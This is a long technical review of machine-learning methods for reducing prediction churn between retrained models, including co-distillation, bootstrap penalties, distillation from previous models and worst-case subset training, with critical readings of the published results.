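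If λ is zero, this is bagging with two networks. The two samples share about 40 percent of the pool's molecules, and each contains about another 23 percent that the other lacks. When λ is positive and a molecule is in only one network's sample, the other network never trains on its label but learns to match the first network's prediction.

The table compares churn for the two methods, which take about the same training time.

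| Dataset | Bag of two (%) | Twin-bootstrap (%) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DILI | 12.8 | 14.1 | +10% |
| CYP2D6 | 7.3 | 4.0 | −45% |
| Pgp | 7.9 | 6.7 | −15% |
| BACE | 13.4 | 5.7 | −57% |
| TADF | 9.6 | 8.0 | −17% |
| MOF-thermal | 16.0 | 7.7 | −52% |
| BBB-Martins | 5.3 | 0.6 | −89% |
| BBBP | 6.5 | 1.4 | −78% |
| AMES | 11.2 | 6.9 | −38% |

Twin-bootstrap reduced churn by a median of 45 percent, or about 42 percent if churn is averaged over all three splits. It also had less churn than a bag of five on six of the nine datasets. When the networks predicted a number rather than a class, twin-bootstrap reduced the difference between retrainings by 39 to 42 percent, compared with 29 to 32 percent for a bag of two and 55 to 58 percent for a bag of five.

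A bag of two networks draws on as much of the pool as a pair of twins, so neither has a data advantage over the other. Both see more data than a single standard network, which could explain some of their lower churn compared with standard training. Prastalo and Jablonka also tested a version in which both twins train on the same bootstrap sample, so they see no more data than a single standard network. This version still reduced churn on 10 of 11 datasets. On BACE, churn fell from 16.1 to 9.0 percent, while a deep ensemble of five, which also uses one sample, barely reduced it. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the penalty itself makes predictions depend less on the sample.

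Giving the twins completely separate data reduced churn the most, by an average of 10.1 points over the 11 datasets, compared with 7.7 for twin-bootstrap and 5.3 for twins with the same sample. However, accuracy fell by more than five points on two datasets rather than one, so Prastalo and Jablonka chose twin-bootstrap, in which the samples partly overlap, as a compromise.

Twin-bootstrap also made rankings more consistent. On BACE, two retrained pairs shared about eight of their ten highest-ranked molecules, compared with about four for two standard networks. On AMES, the pairs shared six or seven, while two standard networks shared hardly any. Symmetric KL fell by 98 or 99 percent on every dataset, but this is weaker evidence because the penalty trains the twins to reduce it, and it also falls when all predictions move closer to 50 percent.

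Other kinds of penalty don't necessarily help. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, made no detectable difference to churn on three of the chemistry datasets, even when Prastalo and Jablonka varied its strength 10,000-fold. On CIFAR-10, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that weight decay reduced churn from 8.4 to 5.7 percent and raised accuracy from 91.6 to 94.0 percent. Their runs shared the same training data, so weight decay may reduce the churn that comes from changing the random seed but not the churn that comes from changing the training sample. The two studies also used different networks and tasks, and either difference could explain the results.

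### Choosing the weight

Prastalo and Jablonka chose λ on BACE alone. They tried 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 and took the largest value that kept accuracy within two percentage points of standard training. This gave 300, the top of the range, and they used it unchanged on the other eight datasets.

Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, nearly all of it from a 7.1-point drop on MOF-thermal. The average for the other eight datasets hardly changed. Part of the fall in churn on MOF-thermal therefore came from networks that had learned less. Prastalo and Jablonka tuned λ for that dataset and arrived at about 15. With that value, accuracy matched that of standard training, and churn was about 12.6 percent, slightly more than for a bag of five.

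The same weight failed badly on some other networks. Prastalo and Jablonka trained a network, pretrained on ImageNet, on a set of bird photographs called Waterbirds. With λ at 300, accuracy fell from 87.6 to 61.8 percent. Churn also fell, from 11.1 to 3.5 percent, so anyone looking only at churn would have thought the penalty worked. Applying the two-point rule to Waterbirds itself gave λ = 10, with 87.2 percent accuracy and 5.0 percent churn.

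Too large a weight can even increase churn. With λ at 300, ChemBERTa, a language model pretrained on molecules written as text, dropped to 60 percent accuracy on BACE, and its churn rose by about ten points. A likely reason is that the penalty pushed most predictions close to the boundary between the classes, where a tiny change can reverse them. On BBBP, the model predicted the more common class for every molecule. With λ at 10, churn fell on all six datasets tested, but by only 1.4 points on BACE.

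The developer therefore has to choose λ again for each new type of network, and preferably for each dataset. Trying six values is practical for a small network. Prastalo and Jablonka used a more thorough search, with 50 trials for each dataset. Each trial trained two pairs of twins on three folds, for a total of 600 networks before the final training run. Bagging has no weight to choose, and it reduced churn on every type of network they tested.

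### Agreeing with models fitted to resampled data

Matijevic and Yau train one network to stay close to the predictions of many bootstrap models. They first train 200 networks on 200 bootstrap samples and keep them fixed. They then train the final network on the original data with the loss

loss = fit to labels + (λ/N) Σᵢ (1/M) Σₘ |ln fₘ(xᵢ) − ln f(xᵢ)|

where f(xᵢ) is the final network's estimated risk for patient i, fₘ(xᵢ) is the estimate from bootstrap network m, and N is the number of patients. Each training step uses M = 100 networks drawn at random from the 200.

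The logarithm makes the penalty depend on the ratio between predicted risks, so a difference between 1 and 2 percent counts as much as one between 30 and 60 percent. This may suit a hospital with a low treatment threshold, but it gives less protection to patients at high risk.

Preparing the model takes 201 training runs, about as many as a bagged ensemble of 200 networks, but only one network has to run to make predictions. The table gives the average distance between each network's estimates and the median of the bootstrap networks' estimates. Matijevic and Yau used the same measure for their ensembles.

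| Dataset | Standard network | Penalised network |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| GUSTO-I (death after a heart attack) | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 0.088 | 0.057 |
| SUPPORT (seriously ill patients) | 0.092 | 0.071 |

The penalised network ranked patients by risk about as well as the standard one. Using only 20 bootstrap networks already gave some improvement.

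However, the measure favours the penalised network. The penalty is an average of absolute differences, which is smallest at the median, so it pulls each estimate towards the bootstrap median, and the table measures the distance from that same median. The table shows that the penalty brought estimates closer to the median for patients outside the training data, but not how much the final network would change if someone repeated the whole procedure with new data and another 200 bootstrap networks.

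The standard networks were also unusual on the clinical data. Matijevic and Yau measure the share of a network's estimates that are further from the median than 95 percent of the bootstrap estimates for the same patient. If the standard networks differed from the bootstrap networks only through resampling, this share would be about 5 percent. It was 6 percent on the simulated data, but 87 percent on GUSTO-I, 55 percent on Framingham and 58 percent on SUPPORT. Something else probably contributed to the difference on the clinical data, such as how the standard networks were trained. The drop from 0.059 to 0.019 may therefore overstate the penalty's effect on a typical network.

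GUSTO-I has enough patients for a test on separate halves, which would also settle the question about bagging. A researcher would run the full procedure on each half, then compare the disagreement between the two final networks with the disagreement between two standard networks and between two bagged ensembles.

Matijevic and Yau also checked whether the penalty changed which features the network relied on. The rank correlation between the SHAP values of the penalised and standard networks was 0.86 on GUSTO-I and 0.92 on Framingham, but only 0.53 on SUPPORT, where the penalty seems to have changed the explanation considerably. The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures for GUSTO-I and Framingham. None of these correlations is between two penalised networks.

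### Agreeing with the previous model

A company that already has a model in use may care more about how much a new network's predictions differ from the old model's, known as churn, than about whether two new networks would agree. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*. They trained each new network to match a mixture of the correct labels and the old model's probabilities, and proved that this is equivalent to limiting churn directly.

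For one example, let p be the true class probabilities, g the old model's and h the new model's. A developer who wants the most accurate new model within a fixed average distance of the old one has to minimise

−Σₖ pₖ ln hₖ + μ Σₖ gₖ ln(gₖ/hₖ)

where μ is larger for a stricter limit. The terms that contain h add up to −Σₖ (pₖ + μgₖ) ln hₖ, which is smallest when h is proportional to p + μg. With λ = 1/(1 + μ), the best new model is

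h = λp + (1 − λ)g

Training on labels mixed in the same proportions leads to the same solution, so the developer can use ordinary distillation and adjust λ until churn is acceptable. The proof assumes that the new model can represent any set of probabilities. It also limits the distance between the two models' probabilities, which only indirectly limits how many predicted classes change.

Under this formula, the new model can inherit the old model's errors. Suppose the correct class has a true probability of 0.9 but the old model gives it 0.3. With λ = 0.3, the best new model gives it 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, so with two classes the prediction is still wrong. A second update with the same λ would raise the probability to 0.61 and correct the prediction. In this idealised case, the gap between the model's probability and the true one shrinks by 30 percent with each update, and putting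 more weight on consistency would make it shrink more slowly.

In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained an old model on 1,000 examples and a new one on those plus 1,000 more. For each method, they looked for the setting with the least churn among those at least as accurate as retraining from scratch. On CIFAR-10, retraining from scratch changed 52.0 percent of the old model's predictions, a high figure because the networks had few training examples. Co-distillation reduced this to 44.6 percent, and distillation from the old model reduced it to 29.1 percent. Distillation from the old model also did best on all 12 of the tabular datasets they list.

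An earlier method copies the old model only where it was right and uses the correct label elsewhere, but Jiang and colleagues show that this can lead the new model to predict the wrong class. Suppose the true probabilities of two classes are 0.7 and 0.3 and the old model has learned them exactly. In 70 percent of cases the label matches the old model's prediction, and the training target is (0.7, 0.3). In the other 30 percent the label differs only because the outcome is uncertain, and the target is (0, 1). The average target is (0.49, 0.51), so at full strength the method would make the new model predict the wrong class, even though the old model was perfect.

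In two of the experiments, replacing more of the old model's errors with the correct labels made the results steadily worse. The measure exaggerates this because it counts every change from the old model as churn, even corrected errors.

In *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) count only the harmful changes, in which the old model was right and the new one is wrong. On CIFAR-10, such changes affected 6.4 percent of test images after retraining from scratch and 4.4 percent after distillation. They argue that distillation can't reduce these changes much further without preventing the new model from learning from new data. In one variant they describe, the new model is trained to match the old one more closely where the old one was right, which leaves it freer to correct old errors.

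They also show how hard it is for a single network to keep all its correct answers. An update that lowers the average loss usually raises the loss on some examples. In an experiment with 1,000 photographs of house numbers, they altered each update so that it wouldn't raise the loss on any training example, but the network still lost some correct answers during training. This can happen because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, and another class's probability can overtake it even while it is rising.

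Their own solution keeps both models and uses the new model's prediction only if the new model is more confident than the old one, both at the end of training and on average during training. This reduced harmful changes on CIFAR-10 to 2.0 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for ensembles of up to seven networks. It doubles the computation needed for each prediction, and it blocks about as many corrections as new errors, so overall accuracy stays much the same.

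### Penalising a network's own fluctuations

Ahmed, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to be Reproducible*, propose a loss that needs no second model:

loss = fit + λₛ × |fit − fit in the previous pass| + λᵥ × variance within classes

The middle term penalises sudden changes in the loss from one pass through the data to the next. The last term penalises differences between the network's outputs for examples of the same class in a batch. Neither term compares two networks, so any effect on churn must come from steadier training.

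When the loss is lower than in the previous pass, as it usually is, the middle term only multiplies the ordinary update by 1 − λₛ. This is similar to lowering the learning rate, which a developer can do without changing the loss.

Ahmed and colleagues report that, for a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of overall accuracy across 20 seeds fell from 0.14 to 0.08 percentage points with the penalty. In a second analysis, which repeatedly drew groups of 15 from the 20 networks, the standard deviation fell only 9 percent, from 0.207 to 0.189. The second pair of figures is more believable because Jordan's formula predicts roughly 0.2 points for a network with 88 percent accuracy and 10,000 test images.

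The results on other networks were mixed. The largest reported reduction in standard deviation was from 0.30 to 0.07 points, for a small image network on CIFAR-100. For a 32-layer network on the same data, the standard deviation rose from 0.21 to 0.25. The new loss also made one of three forecasting models less consistent in two of its three tests. Ahmed and colleagues say they chose λₛ and λᵥ on validation data, but their algorithm uses test accuracy and they list no validation set for the image tasks, so the gains may partly reflect tuning to the test set.

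Even a real reduction in this standard deviation would not show that individual predictions had become more stable. Ahmed and colleagues would need to report churn from the same 20 runs to show that.

### Softer labels and smoother units

Label smoothing changes the labels instead of adding a disagreement term. With two classes and 10 percent smoothing, the network trains towards probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 rather than 1 and 0, which discourages extreme outputs. Jiang and colleagues mention Bahri and Jiang's locally adaptive version, which adjusts each label according to the labels of similar examples. If an example labelled "positive" has mostly negative neighbours, its target moves further from 1, so a single odd label has less influence.

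Label smoothing lowers confidence, whereas an entropy penalty raises it. Because label smoothing narrows the gap between the top two classes, it can reduce churn only if it also brings different networks' probabilities closer together. In the CIFAR-10 update test, it reduced churn from 52.0 to 47.9 percent, a much smaller reduction than with distillation. It did better against distillation on images of handwritten characters when the old model had 10,000 training examples, beating it by a small margin in 36 percent of the comparisons. However, Jiang and colleagues describe their label smoothing as mixing the labels with the old model's predictions, which is distillation, so it is unclear what these tests compared.

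Smooth activation functions address one way in which training amplifies small differences, when a unit is active in one run and inactive in another. The slope of a standard unit's output jumps from 0 to 1 where its total passes zero. A smooth version replaces this corner with a curve:

output = 0 if x ≤ −c, (x + c)²/(4c) if −c < x < c, and x if x ≥ c

The slope now rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a range of width 2c. This may slow the growth of small differences, and it adds almost no computation to training. It can't remove the differences, because the loss still has many separate low regions and two runs can end up in different ones. There is also no obvious reason it would make a network depend less on which examples are in its training sample.

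### How the methods compare

The studies measured different kinds of disagreement, so their percentages can't be used to rank the methods. The table lists the practical differences between the methods. Training compute is measured in standard training runs and excludes the search for a good penalty weight.

| Method | Training cost | Networks in use | Source of variation | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
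| Co-distillation | About 2 | 1 | Seed and rounding | Lower accuracy if the full penalty starts too early |
| Co-distillation with entropy penalty | About 2 | 1 | Seed and rounding | Little further gain; less reliable probabilities than co-distillation alone |
| Twin-bootstrap | About 2 | 2 | Training sample and seed | Accuracy can collapse if the weight is too large |
| Bootstrap penalty | 201 | 1 | Training sample | Tested only against the median it aims for |
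| Distillation from the old model | 1, plus the old model | 1 | Model updates | Can preserve old errors |
| Keeping the old and new models | 1, plus the old model | 2 | Model updates | Blocks corrections as well as new errors |
| Custom loss | 1 | 1 | Seed | Measured only on overall scores; more variation on some networks |
| Label smoothing | 1 | 1 | Seed | Lowers confidence; usually weaker than distillation for updates |
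| Smooth activations | 1 | 1 | Seed and rounding | Runs can still reach different solutions |

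## Training against the hardest possible split

Penalties for disagreement usually need a second model, but another approach trains a single model and gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss. In *Stable Regression*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2020) look for the model with the lowest loss on the hardest training set that a random split of the data could produce.

### From the hardest subset to a simple loss

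Suppose there are N examples and the developer wants a training set of size a, such as 70 percent of N. Let ℓₙ be the loss on example n, and let zₙ be 1 if the example is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. The developer chooses the weights W that solve

min over W, max over z: (1/a) Σₙ zₙℓₙ, where Σₙ zₙ = a and each zₙ is 0 or 1

For fixed weights, the hardest training set consists of the a examples with the largest losses. But that set changes as the network learns, and with 100 examples and a = 70 there are about 3 × 10²⁵ possible sets. Three steps turn the problem into one that ordinary training can solve.

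1. **Allow fractions.** Let each zₙ be any number from 0 to 1. This doesn't change the maximum, because moving weight from an example with a smaller loss to one with a larger loss never lowers the total. Some best choice therefore always consists of zeros and ones.
2. **Turn the maximum into a minimum.** A linear maximisation problem has a matching minimisation problem, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual has a threshold θ and an excess uₙ ≥ 0 for each example, with θ + uₙ ≥ ℓₙ. For any allowed z,

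 (1/a) Σₙ zₙℓₙ ≤ (1/a) Σₙ zₙ(θ + uₙ) ≤ θ + (1/a) Σₙ uₙ

The smallest possible value of the right-hand side equals the loss on the hardest subset. We can remove the excesses uₙ by replacing each with its smallest allowed value, which is ℓₙ − θ if the loss ℓₙ is above the threshold θ, and zero otherwise.

The final objective is

min over W and θ: θ + (1/a) Σₙ max(ℓₙ − θ, 0)

If four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, the two largest losses have a mean of 0.85. With a = 2, the formula also gives 0.85 at the best threshold.

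| θ | Sum of excesses | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

Any threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 gives the minimum. If a = 4, the best threshold is 0.1 or lower, and the objective is 0.5, the mean of all four losses. Setting a = N is therefore the same as standard training.

The training program can adjust the threshold θ along with the network's weights, raising θ when more than *a* examples have losses above it and lowering θ when fewer do. If *a* is 70 percent of *N*, each example above the threshold counts 1.43 times as much as in standard training, and the others don't count.

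This objective predates its use for data splits. In finance it is called the conditional value at risk, or expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst share of cases. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) gives the same formula, with 1 − ε in place of a/N. Fan, Lyu and colleagues proposed training classifiers on the average of the k largest losses in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (2017). This is the average loss when k = N and the maximum loss when k = 1. The objective belongs to distributionally robust optimisation, a family of methods that minimise the loss under the worst of several possible data distributions.

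Bertsimas, Dunn and Paskov (2022) say in *Stable Classification* that they use the worst training set, rather than an average over many sets, mainly because it is easier to compute. But the average over all possible training sets is just the ordinary mean loss over all the data, because every example appears in the same share of the sets, a/N. Any benefit over standard training must therefore come from the extra weight on hard examples.

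### Linear regression

Bertsimas and Paskov tested the method on ten public datasets and two simulated ones, each with 23 to 30,000 examples. They set aside a random 10 percent of the examples for testing, then fitted one model to a random training set and another to the hardest training set of the same size. They did this 1,000 times for each dataset. The table gives the average improvement in squared error on the test data. The lasso is the regression that shrinks or removes weak predictors.

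| Training/validation split | Ordinary regression (%) | Lasso (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 15.1 | 10.8 |
| 60/40 | 10.1 | 5.3 |
| 70/30 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 80/20 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 90/10 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The optimised model has an advantage in this comparison because it can use all the data outside the test set. Finding the hardest half means calculating the loss on every example, and the hardest half changes as the coefficients change. The random model never uses the labels in the other half to fit its coefficients. Bertsimas and Paskov recognise this and call cross-validation a fairer comparison, since it also uses all the data. For the lasso, the optimised model improved on 5-fold cross-validation by only 0.75 percent and on 10-fold by only 0.43 percent.

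On a dataset of 103 concrete samples with 50/50 splits, the lasso's squared error was 77.6 for random training sets and 62.1 for the hardest ones. Five-fold cross-validation, which trains on more of the data, had an error of 63.1 without any worst-case training.

Bertsimas and Paskov suggest that the gains are largest at 50/50 because the optimisation has more ways to divide the data. A simpler explanation is that the random model trains on the least data at 50/50. Some of this disadvantage may remain even in the comparison with cross-validation. They describe keeping the coefficients from the fold with the lowest validation error, so the chosen model had trained on only 80 or 90 percent of the available data, whereas developers usually refit the model on all of it. Comparing the method with ordinary regression on all the available data (a = N) would isolate the effect of concentrating on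 hard examples.

The coefficients also varied less from run to run. With 50/50 splits, their standard deviation improved by an average of 48 percent for the lasso, but the comparison again favours the optimised model because its runs share more data. Two random training sets had about 45 percent of their examples in common, while the data available to two optimised models overlapped by about 90 percent. Against cross-validation, the improvement was less than 1 percent. The optimised 80/20 lasso's coefficients were less variable than those from 5-fold cross-validation on eight datasets, more variable on two, and equally variable on the other two.

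Two of the optimised method's other advantages held up better when it was compared with cross-validation. In simulations where only some features affected the outcome, it was usually better at identifying them. The strength of its lasso penalty also varied 22 to 26 percent less on average, though it varied much more on a computer hardware dataset.

### Other classifiers

*Stable Classification* tests individual predictions more directly. For each of 30 datasets, Bertsimas, Dunn and Paskov drew 100 bootstrap samples from the training data, fitted a model to each, and applied all the models to the same test set. They calculated the variance of each test example's predicted probability across the 100 models, then averaged these variances. The original and worst-case models used the same bootstrap samples, so this is a much fairer test of whether predictions depend on the sample.

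The researchers could use the formula with θ for logistic regression and for support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. Decision trees and random forests needed one of two approximations. The first draws 20 random subsets and minimises the loss on the one where the loss is highest. The second, called cutting planes, finds the hardest subset for the current model, adds it to a list, refits the model to do well on every subset in the list, and repeats. The table gives averages over the 30 datasets when the researchers tuned the settings by cross-validation.

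| Model and method | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, worst-case (%) | Variance, original | Variance, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, formula | 77.9 | 81.3 | 0.0075 | 0.0039 |
| Logistic regression, formula | 67.1 | 66.3 | 0.0086 | 0.0074 |
| Random forest, 20 subsets | 85.4 | 85.4 | 0.0138 | 0.0136 |
| Random forest, cutting planes | 85.4 | 84.2 | 0.0138 | 0.0128 |
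| Single tree, 20 subsets | 82.9 | 82.6 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Single tree, cutting planes | 82.9 | 82.4 | 0.021 | 0.022 |

The support vector machine improved on both measures. Its predicted probabilities typically moved by about 6 percentage points between bootstrap samples, down from 9. The gains may have been concentrated in a few datasets, because the method's average rank for stability improved much less than the average variance did. When the researchers tuned the settings on a single split instead, the original's average rank among the four versions they tested was 2.43, and the worst-case model's was 2.37.

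For the other models, lower variance mostly came with slightly lower accuracy. Cutting planes also made the random forests' explanations less stable, although the forests' predictions varied a little less. The standard deviation of their feature importance scores rose from 0.003 to 0.014.

These results show that training on hard examples can reduce dependence on the sample, but they don't show that it will in a neural network. The variance fell most for support vector machines, which, unlike networks, have one best solution for a given dataset.

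### The neural-network version

In *Holistic Deep Learning*, Bertsimas and colleagues applied the same objective to networks, along with separate terms that remove unneeded weights and protect against small changes to the input. They tested each combination on 45 tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they held out a fixed 20 percent of the data for testing and split the rest into training and validation sets in ten random ways. They measured stability by worst-split accuracy, the lowest test accuracy among the ten resulting networks.

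The stability term adds almost no computation. Networks trained with it processed as many batches per second as standard networks and needed the same number of steps. However, the developer also has to choose a. The researchers tried 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent of the training data, which made four times as many combinations of settings as for the standard network. Using 100 percent is the same as standard training, so the researchers could select it for the "stable" method whenever concentrating on hard examples didn't help.

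On Fashion-MNIST, worst-split accuracy rose from 91.5 to 91.8 percent, while average accuracy rose from 91.8 to 91.9. In the appendix results, where settings were chosen separately for each measure, worst-split accuracy rose by 0.22 points on Fashion-MNIST and 0.01 on MNIST, and fell by 0.15 on CIFAR-10.

The gain on Fashion-MNIST could easily be due to chance. If test scores follow a roughly normal distribution, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. In the appendix, the standard network's lowest score was 0.24 points below its average, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.16 points. Even if the two methods were equally good, the difference between their lowest scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.13 points, so a gain of 0.22 points is not strong evidence of an improvement.

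The tabular results are mixed too. With the stability term alone, worst-split accuracy rose on 18 of the 45 datasets, fell on 18 and stayed the same on nine. It rose by 0.45 points on average, slightly less than the 0.53-point rise in mean accuracy. All of the net gain in worst-split accuracy came from the 13 datasets on which the standard network was between 70 and 90 percent accurate. On these, worst-split accuracy rose by 1.6 points and mean accuracy by 1.0.

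The researchers tuned the settings separately for each measure, so the mean and worst accuracy may describe different networks. On one small dataset of heart scans, the standard network's worst accuracy is 40.7 percent and its average is 40.0 percent, which would be impossible if both figures came from the same ten networks.

For users who mainly want stability, Bertsimas and colleagues recommend combining the stability term with the one that protects against small input changes. This combination has better results. Worst-split accuracy rose on 23 tabular datasets, fell on nine and stayed the same on 13, for an average gain of 0.60 points. Training took 2.7 times as long. There were also 20 times as many combinations of settings to choose from as for the standard network, and this wider search may account for part of the gain.

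### What worst-split accuracy measures

Worst-split accuracy can improve because every network becomes more accurate, even if the scores vary as much as before. Worst-split accuracy also depends on the number of splits. With 100 splits instead of ten, the lowest score would be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, and the same method would look less stable.

Like average accuracy, it doesn't show whether networks agree on individual cases. On a large test set, even a big drop in churn would barely change the measure. If errors are independent from one example to the next, as they nearly were in Jordan's experiments, then for ten splits

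worst-split accuracy ≈ mean accuracy − 1.54 × √(churn/(2n))

where n is the number of test examples. With 14,000 test images, as in the Fashion-MNIST experiment, cutting churn from 8 to 4 percent would raise worst-split accuracy by only about 0.08 points. An increase of 0.1 points in mean accuracy would have a larger effect.

The ten networks in *Holistic Deep Learning* all classified the same test examples, so their stored predictions would be enough to calculate churn. Comparing churn at a = N and a = 0.7N, with the same splits and seeds, would directly test whether the stability term makes predictions more consistent.

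### When a network fits every training example

A large network can often reduce its loss to almost zero on every training example. The loss on the hardest 70 percent is then also near zero, which leaves almost no room to reduce the worst-case objective further.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found this problem in a related method. They divided the training data into known groups and minimised the loss on whichever group had the highest. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear against water, and the smallest group is the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the network has to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The table gives test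 accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Training | Standard loss (%) | Worst-group loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Usual settings | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Usual settings | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Stopped early | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Usual settings | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Stopped early | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, both kinds of network classified at least 99 percent of every training group correctly. The worst-group loss helped on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. When the researchers stopped training early, the networks could no longer fit all the training data, and the choice of loss mattered much more. A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect on the two image datasets. Protecting the worst group lowered average accuracy somewhat. On CelebA, for example, the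 early-stopped network averaged 91.8 percent, compared with 94.8 percent for standard training with the usual settings.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains why giving training examples different weights may not change the final model. It starts with a linear model that has more coefficients than training examples and uses squared error. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the coefficients. Reweighting changes the multiples, but the coefficients can still move only in directions that the inputs provide. If no input is a linear combination of the others, training can reach only one solution that fits every example, so any weighting that brings the training error to zero must end there.

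This argument also applies to the worst-split objective. The examples it leaves out have smaller losses than the ones it includes, so if the hardest subset reaches zero loss, all the other examples do too.

Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks, but their theorem assumes that every example's weight converges to a positive value. The worst-split objective violates this assumption because it gives easy examples zero weight. Another of their theorems drops the assumption and covers training with a penalty on changes to the network's parameters. With this penalty, if the training loss stays below a small number ε, the network's predictions differ from those of standard training by at most a multiple of √ε. Reweighting can therefore have much effect only if the penalty is strong enough to make the training fit noticeably worse.

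The theory covers very wide networks trained for a long time, and real networks may behave differently. It still gives anyone using the stability term a reason to check the training loss. If the loss is close to zero on every example, changing a is unlikely to affect the predictions much, except through the randomness of training.

### Wrong labels and other outliers

An example may have a high loss because its label is wrong. Suppose 5 percent of the examples have wrong labels, and these have the highest losses. They then make up about 7 percent of the hardest 70 percent of the data and half of the hardest tenth. Worst-case training can therefore concentrate on fitting wrong labels that the network would do better to ignore.

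In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested this with neural networks and the same conditional-value-at-risk loss. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, average accuracy was 68.5 percent with this loss and 69.3 percent with standard training. Accuracy on the worst demographic group was also slightly lower with this loss. The researchers then removed the 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples that a standard network fitted worst, and worst-case training became accurate and steady on the remaining data. When they reversed 20 percent of the remaining labels, worst-case training deteriorated again, while standard training hardly changed.

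On CelebA, the loss raised accuracy on the worst group from 53.9 to 66.4 percent but lowered average accuracy from 95.0 to 82.8 percent. It also made training much less steady, with average test accuracy having a standard deviation of 11.5 points across passes through the data, compared with 0.7 points for standard training. Training in these experiments concentrated on a much smaller share of the data than the 70 percent or more in *Holistic Deep Learning*, where the side effects should therefore be milder.

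The DORO method ignores a small share of the examples with the highest losses and concentrates on the next hardest. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy to 72.2 percent, and in a separate test, average accuracy varied less during training. But a high loss can come from either a wrong label or a correctly labelled member of a rare group, so ignoring too many examples removes the ones the method is supposed to protect. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest when DORO ignored about 0.5 percent of the examples and fell when it ignored many more.

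Later theoretical work has kept the idea of filtering. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes a smoother form of robust training that still tends to overemphasise outliers, and adds a similar filter. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) notes that DORO's guarantee requires limits on the losses rather than directly on the data, which can be a stronger requirement than it appears. For example, when estimating a mean with squared error, limiting the average squared loss amounts to limiting the average fourth power of the data.

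### The case for worst-case training

Paskov argues in *Stable Machine Learning* (2022) that a model that does well on every possible training set has to learn what those sets have in common, rather than quirks of one set that are unlikely to recur in new data. The support vector machine results are consistent with this. But all the possible training sets come from the same N examples. If those examples are unusual, every training set is too, and the hardest one may contain the most unusual examples.

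The claim about subpopulations has firmer support. Bertsimas and Paskov point out that if the loss on the hardest 70 percent of the data is low, the average loss on any group of that size is at least as low. The developer doesn't need to know what the groups are, so a hospital could protect patients who share a characteristic that nobody recorded. Sagawa and colleagues' method, by contrast, needs a group label for every training example.

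The guarantee is weak for small groups, however. If a group makes up a share g of the training data, smaller than a/N, then

average loss in the group ≤ (a/N)/g × loss on the hardest subset

When a is 70 percent of N, the limit on the loss for a group that makes up 5 percent of the data is 14 times the loss on the hardest subset. The developer can choose a smaller a, but the network then learns from fewer examples at a time and wrong labels have more influence. The guarantee covers only the training loss, and Sagawa and colleagues showed that a network can fit a small group perfectly in training and still do badly on new members of it.

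The method also identifies which examples are hardest to predict. Bertsimas and Paskov applied it to more than 100,000 records of patients with diabetes, to predict each patient's next reading of HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. They trained a decision tree to identify patients in the hardest subset, and it was right 90 percent of the time. Readings were harder to predict for patients whose past readings had varied widely, or whose blood sugar was still high after more than 221 days on medication. A clinic could use such a tree to decide which predictions need a closer look. It would still have to check separately which predictions change when the model is retrained, because retrained models can all make the same large error for a patient.

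## Handling predictions that remain unstable

In the chemistry experiments, even bags of five networks gave different predictions for about 4 to 11 percent of test molecules when retrained. After training, a developer can still find the predictions most likely to change and treat them differently.

### Sending the least stable predictions for review

Prastalo and Jablonka suggest ranking test examples by flip rate and having a person check those at the top. On their nine datasets, the top 30 percent of examples contained 58 to 100 percent of all flips when flip rates were calculated from ten retrained networks. With one retraining beyond the network already in use, the range was 48 to 83 percent. Checking a random 30 percent of examples would catch 30 percent of flips on average. The paper's list of contributions attributes the higher range to one extra retraining, but its detailed results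 show that this range required all ten.

The higher range is the best that any ranking could achieve on these data, because Prastalo and Jablonka ranked molecules by how often the ten networks disagreed and then counted flips among the same ten networks. To show how well the ranking predicts future changes, they would have to count flips among new networks. The lowest figure comes from MOF-thermal, where the flips are spread over many crystals. On BBBP and BBB-Martins, the top 30 percent contained every flip, so at least 70 percent of the test molecules kept the same class in all ten runs.

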